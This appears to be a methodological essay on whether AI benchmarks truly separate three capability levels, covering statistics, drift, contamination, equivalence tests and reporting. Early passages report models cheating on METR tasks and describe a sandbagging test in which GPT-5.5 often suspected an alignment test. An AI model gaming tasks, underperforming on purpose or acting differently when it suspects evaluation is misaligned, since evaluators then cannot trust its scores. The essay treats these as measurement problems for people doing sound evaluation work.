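METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure understates a model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model for a skill the task wasn't meant to measure. Discarding the attempts raises a model's score if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, because they would otherwise count as failures. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

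The rule for scoring cheating can reverse the order of two levels. Suppose model A solves 200 of 400 tasks honestly and cheats on another 60, while model B solves 230 and never cheats. If cheating counts as failure, B leads by 57.5% to 50%. If it counts as success, A leads by 65% to 57.5%. By Wang's rule of thumb, both gaps are three standard errors.

The evaluator should read a sample of successful attempts from every model, because checking only the leader would lower only the leader's score. The evaluator can then count the levels twice, once with cheating as failure and once with cheating as success. A chain that appears both times doesn't depend on how cheating is scored. Otherwise, the best remedy is to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. METR believes that the wording of the harness and task prompts can also influence how often a model cheats.

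Refusals have the opposite effect. A capable model that declines dangerous-sounding tasks may be placed a level too low, so the evaluator should count each model's refusals and recount the levels using only the tasks that every model attempted. A model might also *sandbag*, or underperform on purpose. According to OpenAI, the evaluator Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for this by creating a situation in which high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. This result is less reassuring because in 52% of these samples the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition.

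### Answer format and drift

Yang and Wang gave their panel 30 deliberately flawed problems alongside the ordinary mechanics problems. In one type of flaw, for example, the load was too great for the beam to carry. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and a model succeeded if it rejected the problem by choosing "cannot solve" or withholding an answer. Yang and Wang didn't warn the models in the prompt that any problem might be flawed.

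In the first round, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems, Opus 5 rejected 23 and Opus 4.8 rejected 7. An evaluator who had named these three models in advance could have claimed three levels. Opus 5.5 beat Opus 5 on 7 problems and lost on none (p = 0.016), and Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on 17 and lost on 1 (p = 0.0001).

The middle level didn't last. In two further runs, Opus 5 rejected 26 and 29 problems, too close to Opus 5.5's score for the gap to be significant. Yang and Wang then began a fresh collection about a day after the first one started. In that collection, Opus 5 rejected 12 and Opus 4.8 rejected 9, so the lower gap had disappeared.

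Yang and Wang used the same prompts and software, and the model's reported name hadn't changed. Opus 5 solved almost as many of the valid versions of the problems as before, 28 of 30 compared with 29. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the model behind the name had changed or whether its behaviour varies more than the first three runs suggested. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was much steadier, with 28, 29, 28 and 27 rejections. Repeated runs in one session can therefore underestimate how much a score will change, possibly for only one model in a chain.

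The form of the answer had an even larger effect. In the fresh collection, Yang and Wang also tried replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason:

| Model | Rejected, original form | Rejected, new form |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

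The models seem to differ widely in their ability to spot a flaw with the original form, but they are nearly equal with the new one. This is partly because some models had noticed the flaws all along. In the first round, three recent models failed to reject 12 flawed problems between them, but they stated the flaw in all 12 replies. In 11 of those replies, the model answered a corrected version of the problem and marked the original as "solved".

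This doesn't explain all of the change. Opus 4.8 had mentioned the flaw in only 8 of its 23 missed rejections, so the new form probably also prompted it to check more carefully. The form also reduced the number of valid problems solved, from 24 to 19 for Opus 4.8 and from 29 to 25 for Sonnet 5.5, a drop that wouldn't show up in a benchmark that scored only rejections.

An evaluator can test for both problems by rerunning the whole chain on another day and by trying a second answer format. All the models need to be rerun together, because comparing one model's new score with another's old score would mix drift with ability. If the levels disappear when the format changes, the evaluator can read the replies to see whether the models lacked the ability or only expressed their answers differently.

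### Screening items on a panel member

An evaluator who wants hard items may run one model on a pool of candidate items and keep those it fails. If that model is also in the panel, its score will be too low, because some of its failures were bad luck and others reflect weaknesses that the rest of the panel may not share.

Suppose a pool has 20 families of problems with 100 items each. Models A and B each solve 90% of the items in ten families and 10% in the other ten, and five of their strong families are the same. Overall they are equally able. The evaluator screens the pool with model A:

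| Items in the benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 50% | 50% |
| The 1,000 items A failed, with A's original answers | 0% | 50% |
| The same 1,000 items, with a new attempt by A | 18% | 50% |
| Fresh items from the ten families where A is weak | 10% | 50% |
| Fresh items from all 20 families | 50% | 50% |

A new attempt removes the effect of bad luck, because A solves some of the items it happened to fail the first time. But the items still over-represent A's weak subjects. Fresh items from those same subjects leave a 40-point gap between two equally able models. The models score equally again only on fresh items from the full range of subjects.

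Yang and Wang used the fourth row's approach for their harder mechanics problems, with new items from families that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to fail. They acknowledge that new items don't remove the effect of selecting those families, and they limit their conclusions to the five families they kept.

Screening can also destroy levels. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used 18 language models in turn to filter four existing tests. A program trained simple classifiers on each model's internal representation of the items and removed the items the classifiers usually got right. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%.

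The scores were so close that a few items could change a model's rank, and the order depended on which model had done the filtering. Models built on the same base as the filtering model lost the most. The filter also disproportionately kept items that human annotators disagreed on, so the ranking depended heavily on questions with disputable answers. These models are small and old, but the same selection effects can occur with any model.

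The easiest check is to recount the levels without the screening model and any close relatives. For a new benchmark, the evaluator can screen problems with models outside the panel, preferably from several developers, or judge difficulty without running any models. Yang and Wang did the latter for their standard problems, using features such as how many kinds of mechanical behaviour a problem combined. This avoided the bias from screening, but most of the panel still solved nearly everything.

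### More than one ability

Counting levels means ranking the models on a single scale, which can be misleading if the benchmark measures several abilities. Suppose models A, B and C score 80%, 55% and 30% on programming, and 40%, 50% and 60% on mathematics. With equal weights, their averages are 60%, 52.5% and 45%, so a large enough benchmark would show three levels with A at the top. If mathematics has three quarters of the weight, the averages are 50%, 51.25% and 52.5%, and C is at the top. Neither ranking would help someone who needs a model for only one subject.

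The simplest check is to split the items by subject and compare the models in the chain within each subject. If a lower-ranked model does significantly better than a higher-ranked one in some subject, the benchmark doesn't support a single ranking. If the differences are just no longer significant, each subject may have too few items to detect them.

This relies on the benchmark's own categories, which can be a poor guide to what its items measure. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimate the number of dimensions directly from the models' answers:

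1. They make a table of results with a row for each item and a column for each model, marking 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
2. They subtract each item's average pass rate from its row, so that differences in difficulty don't count.
3. They split the remaining variation into independent patterns and calculate the share of the variance, λ, that each pattern explains.
4. They combine the shares into an *effective dimensionality*:

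ED = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

ED is 1 if one pattern explains everything, 4 if four patterns explain a quarter each, and about 1.5 if three patterns explain 80%, 10% and 10%.

Sha and Zhao also applied the formula to the total scores of 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard, and got an ED of 1.7. The models ranked almost identically on two of the six, MMLU-Pro and the reasoning test BBH, with a correlation of 0.96. The 14 subjects within MMLU-Pro gave an ED of only 1.1, although they include biology, economics and mathematics. They then tried 10,000 random weightings of the six benchmarks, and the leading model changed in 38% of them. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

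ED is better for comparing benchmarks than for counting abilities, because pass/fail data inflate it. BigCodeBench, a programming test, had an ED of 29, but only eight patterns were stronger than chance would produce, and at most two or three were reproducible when Sha and Zhao split the models into halves. The method also needs many models. With only seven, ED can't exceed 6, and random answers to a few hundred items would give an ED of almost 6.

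Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ask whether benchmarks with different names measure different things. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often ranked the models as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did. Among the capability benchmarks, only those for summarisation were distinct from the rest.

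They also tested this item by item. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the results and predicted them twice, once with a single ability for each model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using two abilities improved the AUC by only 0.011 between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, and by 0.016 between two reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect a real difference, though, as the improvement was 0.062 between tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they refuse harmless ones.

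Desai and colleagues also found benchmarks whose names don't seem to match what they measure. BBQ is a test of social bias, but its accuracy scores produced a model ranking closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. Many of its questions can't be answered from the text, so a model can fail through poor reasoning as well as prejudice. Across three groups of benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

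These similarities don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are one ability, because the panel ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters and large models tend to be better than tiny ones at almost everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove this general factor. The choice of panel can also reverse a correlation. In Sha and Zhao's data, scores on the MATH and MuSR benchmarks correlated at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 across a selected group of 188.

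When the models in a panel vary widely in general ability, three levels on a reasoning benchmark may be levels of general ability rather than of reasoning, and most other benchmarks might show the same three. To claim that the levels reflect reasoning in particular, an evaluator needs models that are similar in general ability but differ on reasoning tests.

### Contamination

*Contamination* occurs when a model was trained on the test items or close variants, or can look up the answers during the test. If it affects every model, scores bunch near the ceiling, but if it affects only some, those models can form a separate level without being more capable. Contamination can also come from the harness. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a report that an official harness for τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, gives the model examples that overlap the test set.

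A good check is to compare the gap between two models on public items with their gap on fresh, private items of the same kind. Suppose one model leads another by 12 points on 400 public items and by 4 points on 400 private ones. If each gap has a standard error of 2.5 points, the 8-point drop has a standard error of about 3.5, so the drop is probably real. Yang and Wang are keeping a private set for this purpose. They also plan to put a *canary string* in each file they release. This unique marker helps detect whether the file has leaked into training data.

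### Which checks to do first

The evaluator can start with the checks that take the least effort, stop at the first one that fails, and then either fix the cause or make a narrower claim.

1. **Recount the existing results.** This costs almost nothing. The evaluator counts the levels with cheating as failure and as success, without refused tasks, without the screening model and its relatives, and separately for each subject.
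2. **Read the transcripts.** A few dozen successes and failures from each model in the chain may reveal cheating, refusals, formatting errors or lost context. If they reveal new cases of cheating or refusal, the evaluator repeats the recount.
3. **Rerun the chain on another day and in another answer format.** Only the models in the chain need to be rerun, but long tasks can still be slow. Yang and Wang allowed up to 45 minutes per problem.
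4. **Run the chain in a second harness.** This takes engineering work as well as computing time. A single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings. The evaluator can skip this step if the claim is only about particular combinations of model and harness.
5. **Write fresh items.** Private items from the full range of problem families test for contamination and screening bias together, but experts may have to write and check them.
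6. **Compare the benchmark with others.** Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of processing on high-end chips. They have released their data, so an evaluator can run some of the same models on the new benchmark alone and see which existing benchmarks rank them most similarly.

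## How should a benchmark be reported when it does not separate three levels?

If an evaluator finds no chain of three models, the panel may really have only one or two levels, or the benchmark may be too imprecise to show a third. The write-up should make clear which of three verdicts the data support:

| Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Three levels shown | The longest chain has at least three models |
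| Third level ruled out | No chain of three, and the data exclude three levels separated by the smallest meaningful gap |
| Undecided | No chain of three, but the data are too imprecise to exclude one |

Reporting that two models are tied requires its own evidence, because a test that finds no difference between them may just have had too few items to detect one.

### Equivalence testing

An *equivalence test* can show that a gap is too small to matter. It is a test for evidence against the assumption that two models differ by at least some margin, here the smallest meaningful gap, whereas in an ordinary test the starting assumption is that they are equal. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual version, which consists of two one-sided tests. One has to reject the possibility that model A leads by the margin or more, and the other has to reject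 the same for model B.

The evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the paired difference and checks whether the whole interval lies within the margin on either side of zero. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error at one end.

Suppose the smallest meaningful gap is 10 points, and model A leads model B by 2 points. If the 90% interval runs from −3 to 7, it rules out a 10-point gap in either direction, so the models are equivalent for this purpose. If it runs from −9 to 13, A could be more than 10 points better, so the comparison is undecided. Wang's rule of thumb for mid-scoring models implies about 270 items for the first interval and about 56 for the second.

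Two models' scores can differ significantly and still be equivalent within a chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, tested whether each of 12 models scores the same in both languages, within a margin of 10 points. On 900 matched puzzles, four models' scores differed significantly between the languages under McNemar's test, but no difference exceeded 4.8 points and all 12 models passed the equivalence test.

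Showing equivalence takes about as many items as detecting a gap of the same size. If two models are truly equal, the number needed for an 80% chance of success is:

N = ( (1.64 + 1.28) × SD(D) / margin )²

Showing that two mid-scoring models are equivalent takes about 210 items with a 10-point margin and about 860 with a 5-point margin. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tests models on the US law school admission exam, uses a 2-point margin. It tests equivalence on a set of 1,037 questions but not on the official 77-question exam, which is too short. Even if two models disagreed on only one of the 77 questions, the 90% interval for the difference in their scores would reach about 3.4 points, which is outside the margin.

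The evaluator has to justify the margin and set it in advance, because the result depends on it. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of a small model and GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25. The 90% interval for the difference in ratings ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the models passed, but they would have failed with a margin of 0.20.

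Evaluators can reduce this dependence by reporting several margins. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points as its main margin for eight models near the ceiling and also reports results for 3 and 7. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin the data support. In the two examples above, that margin would be 7 points for the first interval and 13 for the second. Readers could then compare it with the gap that matters to them.

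Two models with equivalent scores may still differ in ability, as the near-tie between the two materials science models on an easy exam showed. When scores are near the floor or ceiling, an equivalence test can show only that two models score nearly the same on the benchmark.

### Ruling out a third level

To rule out a third level for a whole panel, the evaluator checks the upper end of the 95% interval for each gap, which is the largest lead consistent with the data. Suppose the smallest meaningful gap is 5 points. If A could lead B by 5 points and B could lead C by 5 points, a third level is still possible. If no three models fit this pattern in any order, the evaluator can rule out a third level.

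When a benchmark has two well-separated groups of models, a report that it does not separate three levels should show that every pair of models within each group is less than 5 points apart. Otherwise, one of the groups could contain two levels.

This check can use ordinary 95% intervals without correcting for the number of pairs. If the panel really had three such levels, the evaluator could wrongly rule them out only if the upper limit for one of two particular gaps fell below the true gap. Each limit is too low at most 2.5% of the time, so the chance of this mistake is at most 5%.

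On small benchmarks, the verdict will usually be "undecided". For example, Yang and Wang's 25 harder mechanics problems show only two levels if Claude Sonnet 5 is excluded. But the data are far from ruling out a third level, because Claude Opus 5 solved six more problems than Claude Opus 4.8, a lead of 24 percentage points.

### What the write-up should contain

Readers need enough information to check the verdict and to reach a different one if their standards differ. The write-up should include:

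- The criterion for a level, the error rate and the smallest meaningful gap, with the date when the evaluator fixed them.
- Every model that the evaluator ran, including failed runs, with a reason for each exclusion. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* names three models that it left out because they had attempted only 120 to 150 of the 406 items, and it releases their answers anyway.
- The number of items, and the number of runs for each model.
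- The harness and its settings, such as tools, retries and token limits. The same paper discloses that its limits ranged from 200 to 2,048 tokens, with no limit for one model. When it reran 11 of the 12 models with a common limit of 512, ten scores moved by at most 4.2 points, but one rose by 10.6.
- The paired difference and its interval for every pair, with item-by-item results so that others can recalculate them.
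- The longest chain, with the names of the models in it.
- The minimum detectable gap, which tells readers how large a difference the benchmark could have missed.
- The likely cause of the bunching, and the evidence for it.
- Every change that the evaluator made after seeing results, and its effect. In March 2026, for example, METR (2026) disclosed that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

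Most of this fits in one paragraph. Here is one for an invented benchmark that shows two levels:

> LedgerFix contains 240 bookkeeping tasks. On 3 March, before running any model, the evaluators decided to count two models as different only if the 95% interval for their gap, corrected for the number of pairs, lay entirely above 5 points. They ran seven models once each in version 1.4 of the harness, with a limit of 2 million tokens per task. Model G's provider withdrew it after 90 tasks, so the comparison excludes it. Models A to F scored 90.8%, 89.6%, 87.9%, 86.7%, 52.1% and 49.2%. The longest chain of separated models has two, such as A and E. Models A to D each lead both E and F by at least 34.6 points (corrected interval for the smallest lead 24 to 45). The results don't settle whether there is a third level, because A's lead over D (4.2 points, uncorrected 95% interval −0.3 to 8.6) and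 E's lead over F (2.9 points, −3.8 to 9.6) could each exceed 5 points. Between two strong models, the benchmark had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 14 points, which is roughly all the room left above model D. Models A to D all solved the same 180 tasks, so a shortage of hard tasks is the likely reason the benchmark did not separate them. After seeing the results, the evaluators corrected the answers to two tasks, which changed no verdict. The appendix gives results for every task and pair, including model G's partial run.

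If every interval within the two groups had stayed between −5 and 5 points, the evaluators could have written that the data rule out a third level.

### Three published examples

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. They compared every pair of models with McNemar's test, concluded that the models form a few tiers, and warned readers not to over-interpret the order within a tier.

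This benchmark probably shows three levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5%, Kimi K2.5 75.4% and Command R 57.7%. Even if the models' errors are treated as independent, the two gaps are 5.1 and 4.7 standard errors, above the threshold of about 3.5 after a Bonferroni correction for 105 pairs. The benchmark can therefore pass the three-level check even if it does not support a strict order of 15 models.

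The evidence for the top tier is weaker. Manrique and colleagues put Gemini 3.1 Pro alone in first place because it was significantly better than every other model, but they mention no correction for multiple comparisons on these questions. Gemini solved 276 questions and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 265. The lowest p-value possible with an 11-question lead is 0.00098, which requires that Opus 4.5 solved no question that Gemini missed. Correcting for all 105 pairs of models lowers the significance threshold to 0.00048, so Gemini's lead over Opus 4.5 can't be significant after the correction.

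The paper discloses weaknesses in its questions. It reports that all the models solved 95 of them and none solved five, so about a third of the questions don't separate any two models. It also lists the ten hardest questions and the likely reason each was hard. Some relied on a document that the models never received, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The paper is less clear about its panel. It lists 15 models, but one passage refers to 16 and another to a "15-model subset". This may be a mistake, but readers can't tell whether the researchers ran another model and dropped it.

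LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, publishes two kinds of rank. The *raw rank* is a model's position by score. The *rank spread* is a range of possible positions. It is like the confidence sets for ranks described earlier, except that LMArena counts one model as better than another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap.

Arena previously published only each model's best possible rank. This favoured models with few votes, because their wider intervals made a high rank easier to reach. Showing the whole spread of ranks corrects this. In Arena's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest score, but the spreads of three Claude entries also include first place.

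Arena calls two models "tied" if their rank spreads overlap, which can be wrong. Suppose A's interval runs from 10 to 12, B's from 7 to 9 and C's from 8 to 11. A's interval is entirely above B's, but Arena would call them tied because A's rank spread is 1 to 2 and B's is 2 to 3. A report would be more accurate if it described overlapping spreads as an unresolved order and checked the gap between two models directly.

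METR had to report a result near the limit of its tasks. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR gave an estimated time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so even a model that solved all five could have a true success rate as low as 55% on such tasks.

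"At least 16 hours" means that the estimate is beyond the range in which METR gives precise figures. It is not a firm lower limit, because the interval starts at 8.5 hours. METR's chart page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, includes a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It also has a dated change log and lists recent models that have no published measurement, so readers don't mistake a missing model for a weak one.

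In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) also said that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. According to METR, the tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the current leaders.

### Changes that create a level on paper

An evaluator who is disappointed by a two-level result can often get a third level without improving the benchmark.

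An evaluator can make a benchmark appear to separate three levels by changing the panel after seeing the results. Adding a weak model can do this, but so can dropping models, because comparing fewer pairs requires a smaller correction for multiple comparisons. With Yang and Wang's standard mechanics problems, for example, an evaluator could keep three suitable models, present them as the panel planned from the start, and claim three levels instead of two.

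Changing the scoring rule gives the evaluator another chance to find three levels by luck. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* scored the same answers by string matching and with an AI judge, and only one of the 12 models kept its rank. DeepSeek-R1-Distill came last by string matching but tied for first when an answer counted as correct if either method accepted it. If an evaluator tries three independent rules, each with a 5% chance of a false result, the chance of at least one false result is 14%.

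The threshold for a meaningful gap is just as easy to change. The gap in the earlier 50-item example failed a 5-point threshold but would pass a 2-point one. Widening the margin of an equivalence test can likewise turn an undecided result into a claim that the models are equal.

Reporting only the items that separate the models can also push a gap over the threshold. Leaving out the other items makes the gap look larger but adds no evidence, as with the zero-information items in the financial benchmark. Reporting only a favourable subject is worse, because it also favours lucky results. If two equally able models take tests in ten subjects, the chance of a significant difference in at least one is about 40%.

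Any of these changes can be justified, for example if a model crashed or a scoring rule rejected correct answers. The evaluator should then report the number of levels before and after the change, and treat the new count as provisional until it is replicated on new items.

### What a two-level benchmark can still do

A benchmark that separates only two levels can work well as a threshold test. LedgerFix can't rank its four strong models, but it clearly separates them from the two weak ones. A company could use it to check whether a cheaper model belongs with the strong group, provided that the difference between the groups matters for the company's work.

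A benchmark that does not separate three levels can also serve as a *regression test*, which checks that a new version of a model hasn't lost an ability the old one had. Items that the old version solves reliably work well for this, even though they don't help rank leading models. If the new version fails six items that the old one solved and gains none, McNemar's test gives p = 0.03. The evaluator should compare fresh runs of both versions, because items that the old version once solved by luck would otherwise look like losses.

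A two-level benchmark can't support a ranking of the models at its ceiling. The top scorer may be the best of them, but its lead could also come from a few lucky answers or a handful of faulty items.

A score of zero for every model does not prove that an ability is absent. If a model fails all 25 items, its true success rate on similar items could still be as high as 11%, and after 300 straight failures it could still be 1%. These upper limits apply only to the harness and settings used.

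Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in its latest tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. This is good evidence that the models did the task badly under those conditions. It doesn't show which model came closest, or that better tools or instructions wouldn't produce a useful design.

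### Publish or repair first?

The strongest reason to publish a failed result is that hiding such results distorts the record. If 100 teams test benchmarks that can't separate three levels, and each test has a 5% chance of a false pass, about five will pass by luck. If only those five publish, readers will see five false successes and none of the failures. A published failure also saves other teams from repeating the same design, and its item-by-item results may help them fix it.

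Withholding such a benchmark also has some advantages. Published items can leak into training data, which makes the benchmark harder to repair. Rankings also tend to spread without their caveats. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that readers often misinterpreted METR's original chart. A table of meaningless ranks could mislead people even more easily.

But a repair can take a long time. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had increased its tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By May, Mythos Preview had reached the limit of the new set. METR published its imprecise estimate for the model with a warning. Its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. Newsroom America reports that this update added much longer tasks. If METR had waited for them, the public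 would have gone six months without an estimate that, though imprecise, showed that the model was near or beyond the limit of the tests.

These objections mostly concern releasing the items and printing a ranking, and the evaluator can avoid both. It is usually best to publish the verdict, the models, the intervals and an anonymised table of which model passed which item, and to keep the items private until the repair is finished. The main exception is a broken grader or answer key. The scores may then be wrong in ways that the intervals don't reflect, so the evaluator should describe the fault and withhold the scores until someone fixes it.
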